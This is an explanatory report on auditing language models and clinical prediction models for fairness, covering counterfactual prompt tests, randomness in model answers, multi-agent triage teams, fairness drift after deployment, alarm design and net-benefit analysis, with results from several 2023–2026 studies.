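Calculating a true-positive rate requires a flag from the model and a label for the correct answer, but an audit of a language model often has neither. When a doctor asks how to treat a patient, the model may write paragraphs of advice instead of a flag, and nothing in the record later shows whether the advice was right. Experts may also disagree on the right answer. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of automated decisions in three fields, experts' labels agreed 67% of the time for emergency triage and 92% for lending.

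Clinical agents are even harder to audit. An agent is a language model that takes several actions in a row, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care, ordering tests and prescribing drugs. Each action affects the next, so a small difference at the start can lead to a different prescription at the end. Auditors also can't check the training data for missing groups, because developers of commercial models rarely publish the text they used.

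When records contain an outcome, group metrics can be computed, but they can miss unequal treatment of otherwise identical patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models on 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, changing each patient's sex and first name. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was almost equally well calibrated for men and women against actual hospital admissions, but it under-triaged the female version of a case 2.15 times as often as the male version.

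### How a counterfactual prompt test works

The auditor starts with cases taken from real records or written by clinicians, and makes one version of each case for every group. The versions are identical except for a few words, such as "Black woman" in place of "White man". One version is the reference, which can describe a particular group or leave out the demographic detail, as in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). If Black and White patients get different answers, a reference without the detail lets the auditor see which group's answers differ from it.

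Testers should request a decision in a fixed format, such as an urgency level from 1 to 5 and a yes or no for each test. If the model will write free text in practice, someone has to extract the decision from each answer, ideally without knowing which version produced it. An explanation can become stereotyped even when the decision stays the same, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared explanations as well as answers, though with automated scoring that no clinician had checked.

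Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. The auditor sends every version several times to measure this, then compares the pairs. If *a*ᵢ is the decision on the reference version of case *i*, *b*ᵢ the decision on the changed version, and *n* the number of pairs, then

mean paired shift = [(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + … + (*b*ₙ − *a*ₙ)] / *n*

flip rate = number of pairs in which *b*ᵢ differs from *a*ᵢ / *n*

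The shift shows the direction and average size of the change. The flip rate shows how often the decision changes at all.

In an invented example, an auditor tests 100 cases on a triage scale where 1 is the most urgent level and 5 the least. Each change moves a case by one level.

| Comparison | More urgent | Same | Less urgent | Flip rate | Mean paired shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White version, then Black version | 14 | 80 | 6 | 20% | −0.08 |
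| White version, then White version again | 9 | 82 | 9 | 18% | 0 |

The 20% flip rate is only slightly higher than the 18% of decisions the model changes when the prompt stays the same. The direction of the flips is more informative, because 14 of the 20 gave the Black patient more urgent care. If race had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 12% of such audits. With 200 cases and the same proportions, that figure would fall to about 2%.

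### How often a model contradicts itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness by running an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases, without changing anything. Its yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini.

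A model's temperature controls how varied its word choices are, and auditors can reduce the randomness by setting it to zero. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, still gave contradictory answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A hospital that will use a higher temperature should run the audit at that setting, because an audit at zero would test a different configuration.

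A flip rate no higher than this background rate doesn't show that a model is fair. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average background rate of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an agent prescribes an opioid in 50% of runs for one version of a patient and 60% of runs for the other. Two runs of the same version disagree 50% of the time for the first version and 48% for the second, an average of 49%. Two runs of different versions disagree 50% of the time. A ten-point gap in treatment therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, so an audit also has to report the direction of the changes.

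### A test with 32 versions of each emergency case

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

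According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a roughly six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, and says the main patterns appeared in all nine models. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one of the models, GPT-4o.

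Omar and colleagues also ran 100 cases five times on every model and found no significant difference between repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that overall rates can be stable even if individual answers often change. But the main findings are differences in overall rates, so randomness is unlikely to explain the large gaps.

### Teams of agents

Some developers combine several agents into a team that discusses a case before deciding, assuming the agents will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. It used 120 real emergency cases from the same Boston hospital as the sex-swap test, and created versions of each case that differed only in a race label.

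Each team had five agents, all copies of one model. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds, and a final call to the model combined the results into one decision. The researchers tried four arrangements that differed in whose answers each agent could read. In the first three, agents could read everyone's answers, only those of their two neighbours in a ring, or only those of the previous agent in a chain. In the fourth, a hub agent could read everyone's answers, while the other agents could read only the hub's.

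The table's middle column counts the independent answers that differed by race. The last column gives the average difference in the team's final triage level between the Black and White versions. A negative number means more urgent care for the Black patient.

| Model | More urgent for Black version : for White version | Team's gap, range over four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 80 : 25 | −0.031 to −0.064 |
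| Mistral Small 3.1 | 127 : 26 | −0.019 to −0.069 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93 : 24 | −0.039 to −0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 63 : 26 | −0.025 to −0.042 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 : 11 | −0.039 to −0.061 |

The team's decisions gave Black patients more urgent care on average in 57 of 60 runs, and the gap was exactly zero in the other three. A gap of −0.05 is small, equivalent to the Black version moving up one level in 5 of every 100 cases while the rest stay the same. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than the size of the gap, although the 60 runs reused the same 120 cases, so they are not independent. A team with one agent from each of the five model families had a smaller gap in the same direction (−0.017).

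In one case, discussion among the agents preserved a gap between the White and Black versions of the same patient, a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five agents chose level 3 for the White version. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but after one round of discussion all five agreed on level 2. Either decision looks reasonable by itself, and the agents assessing one version never saw the other.

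The agents' written explanations didn't reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues asked agents built on two models to explain their decisions. In cases where the decisions differed by race, the agents gave 1,983 explanations, none of which mentioned race.

### Does a team need its own audit?

Wang and colleagues argue that auditing each model alone can miss how a team of models behaves. Their race results only partly support this. All five models already had a race gap before any discussion, so a paired test of any one of them would have found it. But the test could not have measured the size of the team's gap. Among agents in a chain, the gap grew from −0.033 to −0.064 during the discussion for Qwen3 and shrank from −0.086 to −0.053 for Mistral.

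Even these changes may be mostly noise. The arrangement can't affect the agents' answers until they read one another's, yet Mistral's gap before that point ranged from −0.022 to −0.086 across the four arrangements. Differences of this size between runs make it hard to tell which arrangement amplifies bias.

The best evidence that discussion between agents might create a gap between men and women comes from a smaller test using Qwen3 agents arranged around a hub. The agents' independent answers showed no gap in who was sent for scans. During the first round of discussion, the gap changed in ten cases, each time in favour of men. It had disappeared by the final decision, so the test does not show that patients would have been treated differently. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

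Attempts to fix the race gap also show why the whole system needs testing. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the race label from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the agents' earlier answers already differed by race. Telling every agent to avoid stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Removing the label from every agent's input eliminated the gap by definition, and accuracy hardly changed. Real notes would still contain names and other clues to race.

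The researchers' preferred remedy gives each agent a different racial version of the same patient. When all the agents could read one another's answers, the gap between the agents given the Black and White versions fell by 67% to 94%. This result measures agreement among the agents. The final step produces only one decision per case and doesn't receive the race label, so final decisions for the Black and White versions can't be compared.

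### Results for newer models

Tests of newer models have found smaller racial differences. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested three commercial models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The tasks were hiring, lending and emergency triage, and only names indicated race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In triage, the data were precise enough to rule out a gap as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid when the models rated patients one at a time, but not when they ranked patients side by side. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had stronger models than the ones tested.

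In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 clinician-written cases, average pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the largest gap in how often a model offered an opioid was about 10 percentage points.

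The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. A White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

These results don't contradict Omar and colleagues, because neither study tested housing, income or sexual orientation. Sex also still affects some models' triage decisions. In Young and Matthews' emergency cases, changing the patient's sex and name altered the urgency level in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Although Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer often, it treated men only slightly worse than women overall. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs but only 0.4% of the time when the prompt stayed the same, so randomness can't explain the difference. It under-triaged women 1.34 times as often as men.

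### When a demographic word carries medical information

The test assumes that the changed detail should not affect the decision, but in some cases it should. Abdominal pain in a young woman could come from an ectopic pregnancy, so a model is right to recommend a pregnancy test for her and not for a man. The sex-swap study therefore excluded obstetric cases and left other sex-linked cases out of its pairs.

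Race and social circumstances are harder to judge. Sickle cell disease is more common among people of African descent, so race can slightly change the probability of a diagnosis. A homeless patient may have nowhere to recover after an operation, which could justify a longer hospital stay but not an unnecessary scan. Auditors can avoid inventing justifications after seeing the results by deciding beforehand, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, which differences would be medically defensible for each attribute and decision.

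The test keeps the rest of the patient's history the same, so it measures how the model responds to the word but does not show whether the model meets the formal definition of counterfactual fairness.

### Labels, names and the cues in real notes

Most audits state the patient's race, but a real conversation may reveal it through a name or a way of speaking. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated labels in 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and law. It tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B.

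For each cue, they calculated how answers differed from those to a prompt with no demographic information. When the type of cue was the same, the changes for Black and White users were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.98). When the racial group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the race it was meant to indicate. In some cases, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue, so a model could pass a bias test with one type of cue and fail with another.

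A stated label can also reveal that the prompt is a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one profile under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked the four candidates equally every time. But they gave equal rankings when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood too, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical profiles. Varying the candidates' qualifications made the test much less obvious. An auditor can also make a test less obvious by putting each version in a separate request and using cues that appear in the hospital's own notes, with several names for each group.

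### Equal answers can be equally wrong

A model that ignores the case will pass a bias test. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two models repeated that number every time. Their answers could not have shown a racial gap, so the researchers removed the rating from the cases.

Llama 3.2 3B shows the problem more clearly. On six cases written for the study, it gave every racial and gender group identical pain ratings. On the 50 clinician-written cases, it matched the clinician's full answer only 5% of the time, mainly because it nearly always chose the high opioid dose when the clinician chose the low one. Young and Matthews caution that the higher dose may suit some patients. But a model that treats every group identically could still give everyone too much of a drug, so an audit should check at least a sample of answers against clinical judgement.

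### When the shift favours a disadvantaged group

In both the test of agent teams and the pain study, the clearest racial differences favoured Black patients. Six differences in the pain study remained significant when the researchers corrected only for comparisons within the same model and type of prompt. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated race. Studies of human doctors have found the opposite pattern, in which Black patients are undertreated.

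One possible explanation is that developers train models to respond carefully to such labels, but neither study tested this. The shift also does not show that a model has corrected for past undertreatment, because the prompt contains no information about whether this patient's doctors overlooked anything. More care can also be unhelpful or harmful. A gay patient with a broken wrist does not benefit from a recommendation for a mental health assessment, and Wang and colleagues note that needless urgency takes up emergency staff's time and that extra tests and admissions carry their own risks.

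Whether a shift helps depends on how well the model treats everyone else. In the team study, all five models set patients' urgency too low more often than too high, compared with the hospital's triage levels. Rating Black patients as more urgent therefore brought them slightly closer to the hospital's levels in four of the five models, which suggests that part of the problem was too little urgency for White patients. But only 60 cases had a reliable recorded level, and the triage staff who assigned those levels may have underestimated how ill some Black patients were. An auditor would need an independent measure of illness to tell which version of the patient received the right level.

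## Monitoring fairness after deployment

A model that passes every test when it is first used can treat groups unequally years later, even if nobody has altered it, because hospitals admit different patients, adopt new treatments, replace equipment and change how they code illnesses. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, cite a sepsis model that users temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic.

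When such a change affects one group more than another, the performance gap between them widens or narrows, which researchers call fairness drift. Matos and colleagues suggest that the groups that benefited least from a model at the start may be the first to lose. This is plausible, but the longest study of fairness drift only partly supports it.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis and colleagues used records of 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Over the whole period, women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

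On the 2013 test cases, AUROC and calibration did not clearly differ between Black and White patients or between women and men. But the true-positive rate was lower for women than for men, by 14 percentage points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model (95% interval 1 to 34).

The researchers also ran a second version of each model and used an automatic procedure to recalibrate it whenever calibration across all patients got worse. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

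| Model and comparison | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened, as accuracy fell faster for Black patients | Also widened, though accuracy improved in both groups |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Stayed near its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
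| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed, as calibration got worse for men | Stable, so larger than without updates |

The last row shows why an alarm shouldn't be based only on the gap between groups. Without updates, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for men, an unintended form of levelling down. The updates improved calibration more for men than for women and left a larger gap. This row is also evidence against the idea that performance declines first for the group the model already serves worse, since the model had missed more pneumonia among women but stayed calibrated for them.

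Accuracy is a poor measure here too, because pneumonia followed only about 2% of operations. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy, but its true-positive rate fell below the 2013 level. An update therefore needs the same before-and-after table of error rates as any other correction.

Davis and colleagues call their results exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Even this national dataset had too few patients from other racial groups to follow them every quarter.

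### What to log, and how often to check it

The hospital should log each prediction when the model makes it, because later edits to the patient's record can hide which data the model used. The log should include the predicted risk, the threshold, the model version, the inputs (including which were missing) and the patient's groups. It should also show whether an alert appeared, who saw it, what they did and when. Staff can add the outcome later.

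An analyst can compare selection rates, average predicted risks and missing inputs by group every week without outcome data. A sudden jump may come from a data fault, such as a laboratory reporting a result in new units.

True-positive rates and calibration take longer to monitor because enough patients must first have the outcome. The VA performed about 3,700 operations on women in an average quarter. About 1% of all patients died within 30 days, and the rate was lower for women, so at most about 36 women died per quarter across the national system. A true-positive rate of 80% based on 36 deaths has a 95% interval of about ±13 percentage points. A single hospital would have far fewer deaths, but it could still recompute the rates every quarter using the latest 12 months of data, or a longer period for small groups. A longer window gives steadier figures but takes longer to show a sudden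 change.

### Setting an alarm

The simplest alarm flags a group when a metric is off by more than a fixed margin. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes an audit of a model that predicts deaths after admission to intensive care. The audit flagged groups whose AUROC was more than 0.03 below the overall value or whose calibration was off by more than 0.02. It flagged five groups but did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the intervals for smaller groups overlapped the overall estimate.

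A fixed alarm margin produces more false alarms in small groups. Suppose a model's true-positive rate stays at 80% and the alarm goes off when the measured rate is more than 10 percentage points lower. A group with 25 ill patients per quarter would trigger it by chance in about 11% of quarters, while a group with 400 would almost never trigger it.

Measuring the margin in standard errors solves this problem, because the margin is then wider for small groups. More checks also produce more false alarms. Checking three metrics for ten groups every quarter makes 120 checks a year. At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged model would cause about six false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them. A limit of three standard errors in either direction reduces false alarms to about one every three years.

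The price is that a small group can deteriorate for a long time unnoticed. With 25 ill patients per quarter, three standard errors is 24 points, so a fall from 80% to 60% would usually go undetected. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds smaller changes by adding up the excess from one quarter to the next:

new total = max(0, old total + missed patients − expected misses − allowance)

The model should miss about 5 of the 25 ill patients each quarter. Suppose the allowance for chance is 1 and the alarm goes off when the running total exceeds 8. If the model misses 7, 8, 7, 9 and 8 patients in five successive quarters, the total rises to 1, 3, 4, 7 and then 9, which sets off the alarm. No single quarter would have set off an alarm under the three-standard-error rule, which requires more than 11 misses. An analyst can choose the limit by simulating an unchanged model and counting the false alarms.

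The VA study used a different detector, which compares older results with recent ones and selects the recent data for the update. The study monitored only calibration for all patients together. Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals need detectors that also take fairness into account. For groups too small for any statistical alarm, clinicians can review each patient the model missed.

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific hospital leaders and proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. In practice, an analyst could first check the data feed and the labels, then a senior clinician could review the missed cases. A named executive would decide, by a deadline set in advance, whether to change the threshold, update the model or switch it off.

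### An audit of Epic's deterioration index

Epic, a US company that sells electronic record systems, provides hospitals with a model called the Deterioration Index, which scores inpatients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for their risk of deteriorating. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) notes that Epic did not report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

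They tested it in eight hospitals in the American Midwest, where it ran without showing clinicians its scores. The data covered 13,918 hospital stays in early 2021. In 1,436 of them the patient deteriorated, meaning they died, went on a ventilator or moved to intensive care. The researchers divided each group's result by that of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance.

| Group | Reference group | AUROC ratio | True-positive rate ratio |
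|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity not disclosed | Non-Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | White | Above 1 | 0.64 |
| Black | White | Above 1 | 1.21 |
| Under 60 | 60 or over | Above 1 | 0.56 |

An auditor who looked only at AUROC would be concerned only about patients who had not disclosed their ethnicity. But at the chosen threshold, the model identified a much smaller share of deteriorating patients under 60 than of older ones. It probably ranked younger patients well but gave them lower scores overall, so fewer reached the threshold. AUROC can't detect this problem. Byrd and colleagues also found that the index consistently overestimated risk, but did not compare its calibration across groups.

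Adding ratios together can hide the problem again. The researchers summed the ratios for AUROC, true-positive rate and positive predictive value, so the reference group scores 3. Patients under 60 scored above 3 even though one of their ratios was 0.56, because their positive predictive value ratio was 1.56.

The result for American Indian and Alaska Native patients rests on only 33 stays with deterioration, and at most 12 more correct flags would have closed the gap. Byrd and colleagues suggest that unequal care may have distorted the label, because the hospitals might have moved White patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients. This explanation doesn't fit the low ratio well. If American Indian patients were moved only when they were sicker, their scores should have been higher and the model should have found more of them.

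*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the index, with large differences between studies. Byrd and colleagues found 0.76 when they counted every prediction and 0.69 when they counted each stay once. A hospital therefore needs its own results, as it does for any model that moves to a new site.

### Fairboard and brain-imaging models

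Software can make repeated checks easier. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) presents a free dashboard that lets users compare a model's performance across patients without writing code. The team used its methods to test 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, with data from 648 patients.

The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure and the part of the tumour, while the choice of model explained only 4% to 22%. Replacing one model with another would therefore still produce poor outlines for many of the same patients.

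Clinical differences affected the models' performance most. The models did worse on patients who had only had a biopsy than on those whose surgeons had fully removed the tumour, and tumour type also had a large effect. Whole-tumour outlines were slightly better for men, but the difference fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. The analysis did not include race. Errors also clustered in particular parts of the brain, a pattern that a comparison of average scores would miss.

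Newer models tended to be more accurate and more equal, but none guaranteed equal performance. Ruffle and colleagues assessed equality with measures from economics, such as the Gini coefficient, which show how unevenly performance is spread across individual patients. These measures don't show whether the badly served patients belong to the same group. For routine monitoring, a hospital would also need experts to outline a regular sample of tumours by hand, so that the dashboard can compare the model's outlines with correct ones.

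### When a successful alert changes the label

A useful alert can make the model look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to the alert by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays normal, and the correct prediction is recorded as a false positive.

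This can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose the model from the two-group example predicts a future complication with a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups. Treatment after an alert prevents half of the predicted complications in group A but only a tenth in group B, perhaps because doctors respond more slowly to group B's alerts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would have had the complication | 160 | 80 |
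| Of these, patients who still had it | 80 | 72 |
| Unflagged patients who had it | 40 | 20 |
| True-positive rate according to the records | 80/120 = 67% | 72/92 = 78% |

The model appears to perform worse for group A, the group it helped more. A developer who "corrected" this gap would be responding to the treatment's success.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the size of the error. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured true-positive rate was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. They propose a correction:

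true-positive rate = 1 − P(outcome and no alert) / [P(outcome) + share of patients in whom alerts prevented it]

For group A this is 1 − 0.04/(0.12 + 0.08), or 80%, which is the true rate. The last term is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues multiply the treatment's effect by the share of patients treated, once for the period before the model's introduction and once for the period after, and take the difference. This requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, but unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can bias that estimate. A fairness audit would need a separate estimate for each group. So far the evidence comes from simulations, and the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

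A hospital could also withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients to get clean labels, but this becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues also report that an existing CUSUM method for detecting calibration changes becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, remains accurate if the model affects care only through its alerts, so an auditor can compare it with the same group's earlier value. A silent run before launch, like the one in the Epic audit, provides a baseline that alerts haven't affected.

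Mistaking a harmful model for a safe one is more dangerous than the opposite error because nothing appears to be wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may die as a result, which makes the prediction correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can keep its performance after deployment while its use harms patients, and that a fall in AUROC can be a sign of benefit. If the harm falls mainly on one group, good performance figures won't reveal it.

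### When clinicians respond unequally

Care can be unequal even when a model flags the same share of ill patients in each group. If a model flags 80% of ill patients in two groups, but doctors act on 90% of those flags in one group and 60% in the other, the alerts lead to treatment for 72% of ill patients in the first group and 48% in the second.

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones et al., 2026) examined 2.8 million primary-care alerts in New York, such as reminders about screening and medicines. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. They responded slightly less often for Black patients than for White patients, but no racial difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the alert and the clinician. However, if Black patients more often see clinicians who ignore alerts, adjusting for the clinician removes a difference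 that still affects their care.

The alerts themselves differed more. Compared with preventive-care alerts, medication alerts were less than half as common for Black patients as for White patients, and alerts about social circumstances were about 2.5 times as common. Some differences may be medically justified, such as more screening alerts for women. The researchers also tried to calculate how much the mix of alerts explained unequal responses, but one odds ratio was about 10²⁸, which suggests the statistical model was unstable.

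An audit can also track what happens after an alert. HealthManagement's *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarises a 2025 study, by Colacci and colleagues, of CHARTwatch, which warns staff about deteriorating patients on general medical wards. The true-positive rate was similar across the groups studied. After the hospital introduced the system, the share of patients with a new code-status order, which records whether to attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients but did not change significantly among other patients.

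The summary describes this as an improvement for patients whom staff had overlooked. That may be right, but an auditor should check what the orders said and whether patients had a proper discussion first. The study had no data on how clinicians used the alerts, so it can't show whether they responded equally. A log of responses would let an auditor compare responses for patients with the same predicted risk, and reviewing a sample of overrides would show which were sound.

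### How many hospitals check for bias

More US hospitals are checking their models, but many still don't. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey responses from 2,562 hospitals, about three-quarters of which used predictive models. Among the hospitals using them, the share that had checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, and the share that had done so for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%. In 2024, 58.1% reported evaluating or monitoring models after introducing them.

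These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor fairness. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) explains that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's own data, but a hospital that checked for bias once could give the same answer as one that checks every quarter. The answers also don't show which groups or metrics the hospitals used.

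Checking a model locally can reveal problems that don't show up in its overall results. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025), a health system examined its own model of emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. For emergency visits, the true-positive rate at the chosen threshold was lowest among Hispanic patients and those recorded as "other".

Many hospitals would first have to find out who developed their models. In Huang and colleagues' data, the share that did not know rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Without that information, a hospital doesn't know whom to ask about a model's label or training data, and the repeal of US disclosure rules would make the answers harder to get.

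## What fairness metrics cannot settle in clinical decisions

Two groups of patients can receive very different care even when a model's error rates are the same for both, because care also depends on what happens after the prediction. An audit of error rates can therefore miss a group that is badly served, or find a large gap that changes nobody's treatment.

### Equal rates and unequal care

A model's flag does little for a patient who can't get the test it recommends. Gao and colleagues note that fewer than a fifth of rural emergency departments in Canada have their own CT scanner. Suppose that, in both cities and rural areas, a model flags 80% of head-injury patients who are bleeding inside the skull. The model satisfies equal opportunity, but most of the flagged rural patients have to travel to another hospital for a scan. If the model instead reads CT scans, hospitals without a scanner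 can't use it, and their patients don't appear in the audit.

Equal accuracy can also hide unequal harm. In an invented example, groups J and K each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and a model correctly classifies 90% of each group. It misses 80 illnesses and raises 20 false alarms in group J, but misses 20 illnesses and raises 80 false alarms in group K. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* describes this pattern as undertreatment of one group and overtreatment of the other, and argues that the disease determines which is worse. Overtreatment after breast screening can include needless surgery. Rabies is so dangerous that doctors treat patients even after a negative test, so a difference between groups in that test's true-positive rate would not change anyone's treatment.

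The effect of a performance gap also depends on how clinicians use the model. Gao and colleagues describe a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and finds a smaller share of cancers in women aged 40 to 49 than in older women. A radiologist who checks only the marked areas will miss the cancers the program misses, while one who reads the whole image first may miss few of them. An audit of the program would give the same result for both radiologists.

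The size of a performance gap between groups does not show how much it matters. Matos and colleagues point out that a difference between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60, and they question whether statistical significance alone justifies action.

### Weighing useful flags against needless ones

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts a penalty for the well patients it flags:

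net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. The weight *w* is the odds at the decision threshold *t*, or *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 20%, *w* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so four needless interventions offset the benefit of one useful one.

In the two-group example from the first section, the model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. If its threshold is 20%, the net benefits are

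group A: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.140

group B: 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.0575

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 0.140 | 0.0575 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | −0.125 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.140 is equivalent to finding 140 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The model helps both groups because it does better in each than treating everyone or treating no one. Its error rates are the same in both, so group B's lower net benefit comes from its lower prevalence. Even a perfect model would reach only 0.100 in group B, compared with 0.200 in group A.

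A different treatment can reverse the conclusion for one group. Suppose a hospital used the same flags to select patients for a riskier treatment, where one needless intervention does as much harm as a useful one does good. Per 1,000 patients, group A would still benefit overall (160 useful − 80 needless = 80), but group B would be harmed (80 useful − 90 needless = −10). The model would satisfy equalised odds with either treatment.

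### Comparing groups that start out unequal

Ordinary net benefit is a good way to compare models for the same patients, but it can mislead when an auditor compares groups. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace the problem to a term that the usual formula leaves out. Let *a* be the value of a true positive, *c* of a false negative and *d* of a true negative. If the threshold correctly reflects the harms and benefits, the average value per patient is

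*d* − (*d* − *c*) × prevalence + (*a* − *c*) × net benefit

Analysts normally drop the prevalence term because it is the same for every model applied to the same patients, but it differs between groups. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 in both groups, even though it leaves 200 ill patients untreated in group A and 100 in group B.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put the term back and set *d* to 1 and *c* to 0, which gives

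subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the illness's harm that treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group scores 1 if the illness causes it no harm, and 0 if everyone in it is ill and untreated.

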